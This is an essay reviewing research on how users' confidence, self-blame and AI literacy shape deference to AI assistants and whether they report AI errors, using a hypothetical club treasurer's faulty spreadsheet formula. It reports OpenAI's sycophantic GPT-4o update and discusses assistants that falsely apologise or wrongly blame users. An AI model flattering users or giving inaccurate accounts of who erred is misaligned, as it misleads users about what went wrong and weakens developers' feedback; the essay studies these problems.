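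Research with generative AI supports the original idea that people's confidence in themselves and their confidence in the AI both affect how much they defer to it. For *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to plan four events, such as a camping trip, with the option of seeing advice from ChatGPT. People asked for advice more often if they had less confidence in their own planning and more confidence in the AI. Both kinds of confidence also predicted how closely their plans resembled the advice. *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping*, a 2025 study of AI-assisted decisions, found that people's self-confidence affected how often they accepted recommendations, whatever the AI's stated accuracy. They also accepted more recommendations when the stated accuracy was higher.

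Few of these researchers measured blame. One study that did, *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), found that people felt less self-blame after following a wrong suggestion from a computer than from a person. If so, a computer's bad advice should feed the loop less than a person's. The study's findings are preliminary, and related emotions such as regret showed no clear difference. They also seem to conflict with those of Nyilasy and colleagues, whose participants took more responsibility when their teammate was an AI system. But Nyilasy's participants didn't know who had made the mistake, whereas people who follow a wrong suggestion know where it came from.

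### Experience and wrong advice

If low self-confidence leads to deference, people with little experience should follow wrong advice more often. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms and classified each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. An apparent AI system, which the researchers had simulated, suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

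| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so those cases alone would not have shown which radiologists could cope without it. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that inexperienced radiologists were also less confident in their own ratings. This fits the idea that low self-confidence leads to deference, but these radiologists also knew less, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also didn't test how the radiologists explained their mistakes.

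The figures probably overstate the problem in hospitals. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the first ten suggestions served to make the system seem credible, and that the researchers chose the error rate. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every mammogram, so we don't know how many of the 12 they would have misjudged without one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. Nine doctors read brain scans with and without an AI system, which sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers judged 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. Still, the pattern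 matches the mammography experiment, except that the most experienced readers were not misled.

### When users borrow the AI's confidence

Self-confidence can change with how sure the AI seems, as well as with results. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 270 people make 40 predictions about incomes alone, then 40 with an AI system that stated its confidence in each of its own predictions, then 40 more alone. The AI's stated confidence averaged 80.4%. Participants' confidence in their own predictions moved closer to that figure while they worked with the AI, and was still closer than at the start when they worked alone again.

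Participants were right only about 64% of the time without help, and their accuracy did not improve. Most were already overconfident, though less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence made them more overconfident. At the start, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident (r = 0.17), but this relationship had practically disappeared by the end (r = 0.03). Participants' confidence moved less towards the AI's when they learned after each decision whether they were right.

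*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI separates how competent people feel from how well they perform. It cites this experiment as evidence that an AI's certainty is "socially contagious". But every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence. Comparing a confident AI with a hesitant one would better test whether people copy the AI or drift towards a typical level of confidence.

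Chatbots rarely state their confidence as a percentage, but people may assume they are sure anyway. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports six experiments that compared how much confidence participants attributed to an AI and to a human. In five of them, participants attributed more to the AI. The treasurer's assistant gave him a formula with no sign of doubt, which may have made him surer of the £930 than if a fellow member had worked it out.

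Colombatto and colleagues found that even faulty advice can raise confidence. They had removed an important step from each of ChatGPT's plans without telling the participants. People who requested advice wrote plans that were about twice as complete overall, but only 15% of their plans included the missing step, compared with 30% of the plans by people who declined it. Participants' confidence in themselves or in the AI did not predict whether they included the missing step. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in both the AI and themselves. An error that nobody notices can therefore leave T and S higher than before.

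### AI literacy and bad advice

One might expect that knowing how AI systems fail would protect people from both overtrust and misplaced self-blame. In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI?*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues designed an experiment that resembles the treasurer's situation. A coding assistant that can't see a data file has to guess its column names, and may invent some that don't exist. A programmer could blame the assistant or the missing information in the prompt. The researchers expected people who knew more about AI to follow bad advice less often and to judge the assistant more fairly afterwards, because they would understand what information it had lacked.

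According to a summary of the results on the website OwnYourAI, among 542 American programmers, those with higher AI literacy relied less on the assistant's advice, especially when it was flawed. OwnYourAI also reports that people tended to attribute bad advice to the AI rather than to the situation. This account is second-hand and may be inaccurate, but if it is right, the programmers made the opposite mistake to the treasurer, blaming the assistant for something the request had left out. They had less reason to suspect themselves because they knew how to program.

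Teaching people about AI has had mixed results. University of Warwick's *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* found that a short lesson did not significantly reduce students' reliance on wrong answers and made them reject more correct ones. The lesson seems to have lowered their trust without helping them tell good answers from bad.

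A two-hour workshop for French middle-school pupils did better. AI for Education's *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI* reports that the 76 of 116 pupils who attended it before using an AI tool for science tasks were more likely than the others to reject weak answers. The workshop taught pupils why language models fail, and also how to add context to their prompts and ask follow-up questions. The study itself, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), argues that teaching should include such practical habits as well as facts about AI. The study measured changes over a short period, and weak answers are easier to reject than convincing wrong ones.

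### People who overrate themselves

The loop starts with a user who has too little self-confidence. Many people have too much, and they tend to rely on AI too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than others, and so missed correct advice.

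The researchers also tried a tutorial that showed participants the right answers and explained their mistakes. It made people's views of their own performance more accurate, and those who had overrated themselves used the AI somewhat better, although the improvement was not statistically significant. But people who had underrated themselves used the AI significantly worse, and their performance fell. He and colleagues suggest that these people may have come to feel superior to the AI after learning that it made mistakes and that they were better than they had thought. Persuading self-blaming novices that they are more capable than they think could therefore lead them to reject good advice.

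Students often fail to use good advice in ordinary coursework too. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT for quiz problems. In 66 of them (21%), students followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong, and in another 46 (15%), they ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. Students who blamed themselves in these 112 cases would usually have been right.

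People who use AI also tend to overestimate how well they did. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues studied this in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), using 20 reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. The main figures here come from Dolan's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (2025). The 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT on every question. They got about 13 right, three more than an earlier group without AI, but thought they had got about 17. In a second experiment with 452 people, a bonus for accurate estimates did not remove the overestimation.

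People who understood more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately. Weaker and stronger performers overestimated their scores by similar amounts, although without AI the weakest usually overestimate the most. Participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, and most simply pasted the questions into the AI and accepted its answers.

Participants in the study by He and colleagues overrated themselves and used the AI too little, while those in the study by Fernandes and colleagues relied on it heavily and overrated their scores. These results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of confidence. He and colleagues measured how well people thought they could do the task. Fernandes and colleagues asked people to estimate a score that combined their own work with ChatGPT's, so someone could have little confidence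 in their own reasoning and still expect 17 out of 20 because they trusted ChatGPT.

### Overconfidence before a failure and self-blame after it

The same person could therefore expect too much before a failure and blame himself after it. Suppose the treasurer thinks he is bad at spreadsheets and the assistant is excellent at them. He submits the accounts with confidence, but the auditor finds them wrong. If he still believes firmly that the assistant rarely errs, he will blame himself, as in the earlier calculation about an overrated assistant. Both his confidence and his self-blame would come from trusting the assistant too much.

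Someone who had been confident in their own ability would probably show the usual self-serving bias and blame the assistant. Whether confident users blame themselves may thus depend on whether they were confident in the assistant or in themselves. Li and colleagues' income-prediction study suggests that the two can be hard to separate, since users seem to take on some of the AI's confidence.

None of these experiments shows both stages in the same people. Fernandes and colleagues measured overestimation but did not ask participants to explain their wrong answers. Chong and colleagues measured confidence after failures but not blame. In a direct test, participants would first rate their own ability and the assistant's separately. After doing the task with the assistant, they would estimate their score, learn the real one, and explain the missing points. If the explanation here is right, those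 who had trusted the assistant most and themselves least would blame themselves most.

### What good trust calibration requires of a novice

Trust calibration is how closely someone's trust in a system matches its actual reliability. A novice deciding whether to defer has to judge how reliable the assistant is at this kind of task and compare that with his own reliability. If the treasurer gets 30% of formulas wrong and the assistant gets 5% wrong, he is right to defer in general. High trust in the assistant and low self-confidence are a mistake only when they don't match how reliable the assistant and the novice actually are.

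But someone can trust an assistant the right amount overall and still not know which answers are wrong. Suppose the assistant gives the treasurer 100 answers and five are wrong. If he is 95% confident in each one, he accepts all five errors. To do better, he has to be less confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Fernandes and colleagues' participants did not show this difference in confidence.

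Suppose he finds a rough check that flags three of the five wrong answers and ten of the 95 right ones. Rejecting all 13 would throw away ten right answers to avoid three wrong ones. It would take more time to investigate each flagged answer, for instance by comparing a total with the bank statement or trying the formula on a few rows he can add up himself, but he could cut his errors from five to two without losing any of the right ones. Reflection questions like Ren's can also help by making people examine the answer in front of them.

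The distinction also matters after a failure. Once the treasurer finds the "50", he should stop trusting this formula altogether, but one error is weak evidence about the assistant in general. If 19 of its previous 20 formulas were right, its record falls only from 95% to about 90%. He has also learned that the assistant may guess the length of a list when he doesn't give it, so he can include it next time.

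He also has less reason to lose confidence than he thinks. He couldn't write the formula before the failure and still can't, so his opinion of his spreadsheet skills needn't change. But he did discover the error by comparing the total with the bank statement.

People have some sense of when they rely on AI too much. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), students' assessments of their overreliance correlated moderately with how often they accepted bad recommendations (r = 0.36). Students with more programming knowledge and more belief in their abilities were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. Novices can't acquire that knowledge at once, and confidence without it could lead them to reject good answers. But they can wait until they, or someone they ask, have found the fault before deciding how much to trust themselves or the assistant.

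## Whether inexperienced users report AI errors

Once a friend has shown him the "50", the treasurer can correct the formula and finish the accounts. The company that makes the assistant won't learn about the error unless somebody tells it. The treasurer could press the thumbs-down button under the answer, write a comment, or type "that's wrong" into the chat. Each of these is an error report, and so is a warning to another club member.

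### Four conditions for a report

Before people report an error, they usually have to notice it, blame the assistant for it, think a report is worth the trouble, and know how to make one. The rates in this table are invented, and each applies only to people who have met the conditions above it.

| Condition | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Blame the assistant | 0.5 | 0.9 |
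| Think a report is worth making | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Know how to make one | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| All four | 3% | 19% |

Out of 1,000 errors, the novices notice 400, blame the assistant for 200 of those, think 60 of those are worth reporting, and report 30. If 900 novices and 100 experts each encounter one error, the novices send 27 reports and the experts send 19, so the experts send about two-fifths of the reports although they are a tenth of the users.

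Researchers rarely measure these rates separately. The 15% reporting rate in Li and colleagues' chatbot study, for example, combines all four.

Users may not need to blame the assistant to report an error, because people who think they asked badly can still be annoyed enough to press thumbs-down. Since the 1980s, consumer researchers have studied how much self-blame reduces reporting.

### Do customers who blame themselves complain less?

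*Consumer Reactions to Product Failure* (Folkes, 1984) applied attribution theory to product failures and linked customers' explanations for a failure to whether they wanted refunds and apologies. Customers have a reason to feel that the company owes them something if they think it caused the failure, but not if they think they caused it themselves.

Self-service technology is the closest older comparison with AI assistants, because customers do part of the work. In *Customers' reactions to self-service technology failure*, an Aalto University thesis, 374 people responded to scenarios about an airline or a footwear company. They held the company responsible when the technology or its design failed, and took more responsibility themselves when the process failed. Those who blamed the company tended to confront it or stop using the service. Only confronting it produces a report, so blaming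 the company doesn't always lead to one.

Anger also seems to affect whether users report errors. In *Consumer Responses to the Failure of Self-Service Banking Technology*, a scenario-based survey of 300 people in Tunisia, angrier customers were more inclined to complain. People who blame their own low ability may feel shame instead, which would make them less likely to complain.

Customers who blame themselves may also expect less help. *Online service failure, consumer attributions and expectations* found that people blamed themselves more for failures online than offline, and that blame affected how much they expected a company to do to put things right. Blame explained why online customers had different expectations in the airline scenario, but not in the bank scenario. The paper suggests that companies may be able to offer online customers less after a failure.

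But self-service customers do not always blame themselves. The dissertation *Causal attributions on service outcomes by self-service technology users* found the usual self-serving bias among them.

Dunn and Dahl (2012) disagree most clearly, in *Self-Threat and Product Failure*. In one experiment, people failed to make a mango smoothie with a food processor, and some had a chance to complain to the company. Participants then rated the machine on a nine-point scale.

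| Whom participants blamed | Rating without a chance to complain | Rating after a chance to complain |
|---|---|---|
| The food processor | 3.00 | 4.02 |
| Themselves | 4.31 | 3.29 |

Complaining seems to have relieved people who blamed the machine, but people who blamed themselves thought worse of the machine after complaining. Dunn and Dahl argue that failure threatens people's opinion of themselves, and that they defend it by finding fault with the product. The effect weakened when the researchers prompted participants to think well of themselves. According to RetailWire's *Study*, a trade report on the research, even acknowledging that failure was possible eased the threat.

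These ratings were given when a company invited complaints, so they don't show how many people complain unprompted. A treasurer who blames himself might say nothing for months, then criticise the assistant sharply when surveyed. His criticism might not help the company much, since he would be defending himself rather than describing the formula.

How much harm the error does may also matter. In *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality*, an experiment with 366 people, participants rated a brand most favourably when the consumer had caused the failure, but less so if the outcome was severe. The treasurer might therefore forgive the assistant for a wrong total that he caught in time, but not for one that lost the club money.

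This research suggests that self-blame makes unprompted complaints less likely but doesn't rule them out. Much of it used imagined failures, and participants always knew that something had gone wrong.

### How often people give feedback on AI

Even experts seldom use feedback buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google over nine weeks. The developers pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). Their next messages had a negative tone in about 7% of turns, so they expressed displeasure far more often in the chat than with the buttons. Nam and colleagues attribute the low button use to people's reluctance to interrupt their work.

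*UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of users' experience with AI assistants, counted signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 conversations. Users pressed "dislike" 65 times and typed a complaint 199 times, but they rephrased a request 4,773 times and repeated one 10,337 times. Users may rephrase because they blame their own wording, or because they blame the assistant and just want an answer. In *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an experienced user told interviewers, "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it".

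Sharma and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on beginners. They interviewed 16 people, five of whom had little experience of using chatbots for complex tasks. These five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, were especially likely to abandon a task when the conversation went wrong. Four of them had not known that they could give feedback. One participant said that ChatGPT "never asked me to". Five people are too few to estimate how common this is, but their answers suggest that some beginners don't report errors because they don't know they can, whatever they think caused the error.

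A larger survey points the same way. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They were looking for people who had given feedback, so the 76% who had used the thumbs buttons are not typical. The more useful group is the 78 people who had never given feedback through the site:

| Main reason for not giving feedback | People |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
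| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, so saw no need | 17 |
| Did not know how | 7 |
| Dissatisfied, but thought feedback would not help | 1 |
| Other | 5 |

Of the 78 people, 34 lacked the knowledge they needed to report anything. Self-blame was not one of the listed reasons, so the survey can't show how often it stopped people from reporting errors. Some of the 17 satisfied users may also have received wrong answers without noticing.

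People who had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments, although the association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1). They were no more likely to use the thumbs buttons. Written comments, which can explain what was wrong, may therefore come disproportionately from people who know more about AI.

Developers would also get a much more positive picture of user feedback from thumbs ratings alone than from users' messages. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), about three-quarters of the thumbs ratings that users gave Anthropic's Claude in October and November 2024 were positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that positive feedback was rare in the messages people typed to chatbots, while negative feedback was common later in conversations.

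### How users challenge errors they recognise

Some people do tell a chatbot that it is wrong. Erdal (2025), in *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, a master's thesis at Nijmegen, examined how they do this. Erdal searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT, and found 24 in which users pursued an error over several messages. A close analysis of six of them identified four ways of challenging the chatbot:

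- Users contradicted it from their own knowledge. One asked about an asteroid's number, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?"
- They tested it with questions whose answers they already knew.
- They suggested a cause and asked it to confirm, as in "did you hallucinate?"
- They complained. The thesis takes its title from a user whom the chatbot had repeatedly given wrong links for laptop software.

People can contradict or test a chatbot in these ways only if they know the right answer, so the treasurer could not have done either with his formula. But even without any expertise, the laptop owner could see that a link led to the wrong place, and the treasurer could see that £930 did not match his bank statement.

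One user objected only after three wrong answers. They asked for a paragraph on a Canadian court case about a patient's right to refuse treatment, and ChatGPT wrongly said the case concerned a woman sterilised without her consent. The user repeated the name of the case and got much the same story. They asked again in a new conversation and got a different wrong account. They then wrote "that is incorrect" and explained what the case was about, which they may have looked up in the meantime. If they had given up earlier, the record would have contained only repeated requests, like the thousands that *UXBench* counted.

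The thesis can't show how often people object, because Erdal selected conversations in which they did. Erdal ran one search for users' messages that contained words such as "wrong" and another for repeated apologies from the chatbot. Erdal also left out conversations with blocks of code, which excluded many beginners who were learning to program. WildChat's users reached ChatGPT through a machine-learning website, so many probably knew more about AI than the treasurer does.

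Students with limited knowledge can sometimes dispute an AI's answer by citing someone else's result. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), which analysed students' messages to ChatGPT, quotes one who wrote, "my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong". Messages expressing frustration or disagreement were among the strongest signs that a student would soon stop using the chat, so even students who object may not stay to explain the problem.

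### Do missing reports make assistants worse?

If novices report fewer errors, the reports developers receive will over-represent experts and the errors that are easiest to see. This can affect how developers measure progress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026, states that the model's individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, on prompts where users had flagged factual errors. That is a real improvement on those prompts, but the model may not have improved as much on questions where nobody noticed a mistake.

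Developers don't need a report from everyone who encounters an error. If 10,000 novices receive the same wrong answer and 3% report it, the developer gets 300 reports. Experts' reports also help novices when both groups encounter the same errors.

Under-reporting matters more for errors that experts rarely meet, because experts are unlikely to report them instead. An accountant would probably have told the assistant how many rows there were, or asked for a formula that covered the whole column, and so would not have received the treasurer's formula. If vague requests cause an error, it is mostly seen by people who write vague requests, and they have the most reason to blame their own wording. No study here has tested whether developers miss such errors.

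Developers have other evidence, such as tests on questions whose answers they already know. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* describes trials in which a small number of users try a new model while the company compares thumbs ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI has also used software to classify conversations as good or bad. PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users* reports that good conversations outnumbered bad ones by four to one in July 2025, and that the classifications correlated with users' thumbs ratings. But that correlation relies on the small group of users who rate answers.

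Software also has trouble detecting dissatisfaction from what people type. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested detection methods on 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the users' messages, 17.8% followed such a reply, so guessing would score 17.8% on the study's measure, where perfect detection would score 100%. The best methods scored about 33%. One dissatisfied user typed only "SHORTER". A user who hasn't noticed an error may not be dissatisfied.

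Developers can misread patterns of use in a similar way. *My bad* reports two experiments with scenarios about buying tickets and assembling furniture. Failures reduced satisfaction about equally whether customers served themselves or staff served them, but self-service customers were less discouraged from using the same kind of service again. A company that assumes returning users are satisfied could therefore overlook those who came back despite being disappointed.

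More user feedback doesn't always improve a model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, or too eager to please. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. The company concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). Extra ratings from people who can't tell a right answer from a pleasing wrong one could make this problem worse.

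Users' objections can still give developers information that would be hard to get elsewhere. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues this in its title, though its method also shows that objections need sorting. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan, for example, reflects one person's preference rather than a fault the developer should correct for everybody. The treasurer's objection would help a developer if it included the number of rows and the formula, but "wrong total" alone would be of little use.

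Fewer reports from novices therefore probably distort what developers know about errors, but there is no direct evidence that this makes their models worse.

### Reporting without blame

Norman had seen users keep quiet about mistakes they blamed on themselves. He also argued for collecting reports without first deciding who was at fault. One of his examples is Phobos 1, a Soviet spacecraft lost on its way to Mars in 1988 after a ground controller left one letter out of a command. The controller later traced the error himself, but was not allowed to take part in the rest of the mission. Norman asks why nobody questioned the design of a command language in which one missing letter could do so much damage.

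His model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs in the United States. People in aviation who make or witness an error send in a description of what happened and how they interpret it. Investigators, most of them retired aviation professionals, may call the sender to check details. They then return the identifying part of the form to the sender and remove anything else that could reveal who sent it. Designers have used the patterns in these reports to improve cockpits.

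Norman attributes the system's success to trust. NASA has no regulatory power over aviation, so it cannot punish anyone, and the senders' supervisors never see the reports. He writes that similar schemes in other industries, such as nuclear, failed because reports passed through supervisors or managers, who had reasons to tone them down or think badly of the sender.

A scheme like this would let the treasurer report the discrepancy without blaming the assistant. He could write, "I asked for the travel costs and got £930, but the bank statement shows £1,180. I may have asked badly." Someone who understood formulas could then find the "50". In the invented example, removing the need to blame the assistant raises the novices' reporting rate from 3% to 6%. A thumbs-down button is quick and needs no supervisor's approval, but pressing it means judging the answer, which someone who suspects his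 own request was at fault may not want to do.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots are experts who can describe an incident in detail, and they have a professional interest in preventing the next one. They may also fear losing their jobs, which anonymity can address, while a novice may feel foolish. An AI company would need people or software to investigate far more reports, many of them about correct answers. Norman gives no figures for how many aviation incidents go unreported, so the trust he describes is not evidence that the reports are complete.

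## What the assistant's replies and interface can change

If the treasurer types his complaint into the chat, the assistant's reply may determine whom he blames. The reply could also mislead him, because an assistant can wrongly blame the user or itself.

### Four replies to one complaint

Suppose the treasurer writes that the formula gave £930 but the bank statement shows £1,180. The first three replies in the table are for the failure as it happened. The fourth is for a different case, in which the formula covered the whole list but the total was too low because he had typed one amount as "250 pounds", which the spreadsheet skips.

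| Kind of reply | What the assistant writes | What the treasurer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Blames his wording | "Your request wasn't specific enough. Please describe what you need more clearly." | He asked badly |
| Apologises without a cause | "I'm sorry about that! Here is an improved formula." | Something went wrong, but he can't tell what |
| Names its own error | "My formula stops at row 50. I guessed the length of your list when I should have asked. This one covers the whole column." | The formula missed the end of his list |
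| Accepts blame for his error | "I'm sorry, my formula was wrong. Here is a corrected one." | The assistant is bad at formulas |

How much a reply blames the user is separate from how much it explains. The first reply is partly true, since he never mentioned the length of his list. But it doesn't tell him what he left out, so he will probably reword the request and get the same range again. "You didn't mention that your list runs to row 64" would blame him just as much, but he could act on it.

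After the second reply, he may get the right total without learning why the first one was wrong. With the third reply, he can check the claim by comparing the "50" in the formula with his last row. He also learns what to mention next year.

The fourth reply is kind but false. The "corrected" formula will also return £930, because "250 pounds" is still in the list. Such apologies don't blame the treasurer, but after a few of them he may trust the assistant less than it deserves and keep typing amounts the same way.

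False apologies also make true ones less informative. In the earlier example, a beginner errs in 30% of tasks and an assistant in 5%. The assistant was at fault in 500 of their 3,350 failures, or 15%. If it apologises after every failure, the beginner learns nothing from an apology, because the chance that the assistant erred is still 15%. If it instead apologises for 90% of its own errors and 10% of the other failures, 450 of its 735 apologies are true (61%), so an apology is a good reason to suspect the assistant. If it apologises for half of the other failures instead of 10%, the share of true apologies falls to 24%.

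### Robots that blame their partners

Studies of how people react when a machine assigns blame have mostly measured their opinions of the machine. In *Critic, compatriot, or chump?*, Groom, Chen and colleagues (2010) had people teach a robot their personal preferences. The robot performed poorly and then blamed the person, the team or itself. People responded very negatively to the robot that blamed them, and preferred the one that blamed itself to the other two. These results show that people disliked being blamed, but they don't show whether people believed they were at fault.

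The people in that experiment resembled chatbot users in one respect, since they supplied the information the robot worked from. Poor teaching may cause a robot to learn badly, just as a vague request may lead to a wrong formula.

In *I think you are doing a bad job!*, van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) tested whether it matters if a robot's blame is accurate. They had 60 people on a university campus play a counting game with Pepper, a humanoid robot. A screen then showed that the team had come sixth and which partner had scored lower. Pepper said either "I think I am doing a bad job" or "I think you are doing a bad job". Each statement matched the scores for half of the people who heard it.

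People found Pepper friendlier and more trustworthy when it blamed itself, and were more willing to work with it again. Whether the blame was true made no significant difference to these ratings. If anything, Pepper seemed friendlier when it wrongly blamed itself (p = .056). With only 15 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest drop in ratings when the blame was false. Whom Pepper blamed had no clear effect on how reliable people thought it was, or on how often they followed its answers in a second round.

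A company that judged replies only by how much users liked them would therefore have little reason to remove false apologies. The risk is probably greater with novices, who may not notice when an assistant is wrong. Pepper's partners could see when the robot was wrong because they had the scores in front of them.

Almost all of the people Pepper blamed reacted indignantly, even when the scores supported the accusation. This is some evidence that people don't meekly accept blame from a machine. But van der Hoorn and colleagues did not ask participants whom they blamed, and people can resent an accusation they believe. The researchers also cite *Effects of blame on trust in human robot interaction* (Kaniarasu and Steinfeld, 2014) as evidence that people trust a robot less when it blames them, even if responsibility is unclear.

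### Owning a mistake or blaming the engineers

*Owning Mistakes Sincerely* (Mahmood, Fung and colleagues, 2022), the best-known experiment on apologies by voice assistants, had 37 people order items from shopping lists through five simulated assistants. Each assistant confused two things that share a name, such as a hair bow and an archery bow, and then suggested the right one. One assistant didn't apologise. The other four apologised either seriously or jokingly, and either took the blame or put it on the engineering team.

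The assistant that apologised seriously and took the blame did best. On a five-point scale, people rated it 4.26 for likeability, compared with 3.81 for the assistant that didn't apologise and 3.60 for the one that apologised seriously but blamed its engineers. They also thought it more intelligent than the three other assistants that apologised. People were less willing to use the assistant that seriously blamed its engineers (3.24) than the one that didn't apologise and just said "Let's try that again" (3.81).

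Mahmood and colleagues measured satisfaction, likeability, perceived intelligence and willingness to use the assistant, but not self-blame. None of the assistants blamed the user, and users had little reason to blame themselves because they could compare the order with the shopping list. They correctly identified the error in 180 of 185 trials.

The assistants that took the blame explained that one keyword matched several items, while those that blamed the engineers cited a faulty system update. The experiment therefore can't separate how much people valued the admission from how much they valued a believable explanation.

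### AI doctors that blame the patient

A more recent experiment does include an AI system that blames its user. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) asked 512 people in China to imagine consulting an AI doctor about fish oil supplements. The doctor gave advice that conflicted with what they already knew, then blamed its error either on retrieving inaccurate information or on the user not telling it enough.

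Participants' average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.35 to 3.19 after the bad advice and recovered only to 3.88 after the explanation. Trust was slightly higher when the doctor took the blame (3.99) than when it blamed the user (3.77), but the difference depended on how the doctor looked.

| What participants saw | Trust when the AI took the blame | Trust when it blamed the user |
|---|---|---|
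| A standard ChatGPT window | 3.96 | 3.49 |
| A doctor with human-like features | 4.01 | 4.06 |

The doctors' tone also affected trust. Some gave detailed information about doses, while others offered sympathy with phrases such as "Dear friend, I truly understand your concern about your health". When the doctor blamed the user, sympathy restored more trust than information did (3.99 against 3.54). Of the eight versions, participants most trusted the sympathetic, human-like doctor that blamed the user, at 4.38.

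Chen and colleagues conclude that AI doctors need not always take full responsibility, and that sympathy can keep users from feeling that the AI is making excuses. This is reasonable if the user did leave something out. But sympathy could also make a false accusation easier to accept, and a novice would have no way to tell it from a fair one.

The study measured trust and willingness to use AI doctors again, not self-blame. The closest result on self-blame comes from a question used only to check that participants had understood the explanations, which asked whether the AI had caused the failure by retrieving inaccurate information. On a seven-point scale, agreement averaged 6.29 when the AI had given that explanation and 3.54 when it had blamed the user. The explanation changed people's stated view of the cause by 2.74 points, but their trust by only 0.22.

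This suggests that a single reply can strongly affect what people think went wrong, even when it barely changes how much they trust the system. However, the user in this story was imaginary, and some participants may have just repeated what they had read. Participants who doubted that the AI's retrieval was the cause also did not necessarily blame the user.

### Does it help to name the fault?

The third reply to the treasurer depends on details, and the evidence that people value them is mixed. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people who had never worked with robots solve picture puzzles with a robot arm. The robot sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to pick one up. It then either carried on without acknowledging the error, gave a vague apology ("Something might have gone wrong with me"), or explained exactly what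 it had done wrong and corrected any misplaced or dropped piece.

After the robot misplaced or dropped pieces, both apologies led to more trust than silence did, but the specific apology was not significantly better than the vague one. After the robot froze, the apologies made no clear difference.

The treasurer might benefit more from a specific apology than these people did. They could see a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, so the explanation told them little they didn't already know. He can't see what is wrong with his formula, and a vague apology would leave him to find the error himself. Trust ratings wouldn't show this advantage, because someone can trust a robot without knowing what it did wrong.

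Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, found that people generally preferred apologies with explanations. The 162 participants saw conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a fictional user pointed it out, and the chatbot apologised and corrected it. They compared bare, sympathetic and explanatory apologies two at a time. But they preferred the sympathetic apology after the chatbot gave sexist career advice, and had no clear preference after it invented a reference.

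Some explanations in these conversations were more useful than others. After giving the wrong time for a reservation, the chatbot explained that it had not accounted for the time zone, which Alice could check. After inventing a reference, it explained that it produces answers from patterns in its training data without verifying them. That explanation would apply to almost any factual error it made, so it wouldn't help anyone find the next one. As in the other apology experiments, the user already knew about the error, and the researchers measured which apology people liked.

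Wenzel and Kaufman propose "blame redirection" for people whose speech is often misrecognised by voice assistants. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers seek to reduce harm to multicultural users of voice assistants* describes this as explaining the error without blaming the user. The idea came from conversations with users and directly addresses the inadequacy that some of Liang and Wassink's participants felt, but it has not been tested as a remedy.

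### When the user did make the mistake

An assistant that finds "250 pounds" in the treasurer's list has to tell him about it. Research on tutoring suggests a way to do this without blaming him or falsely apologising. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) studied how an AI tutor should respond to learners' own mistakes. They recruited 400 adults who could not write an equation for the length of fencing around a field and gave them three practice problems of this kind.

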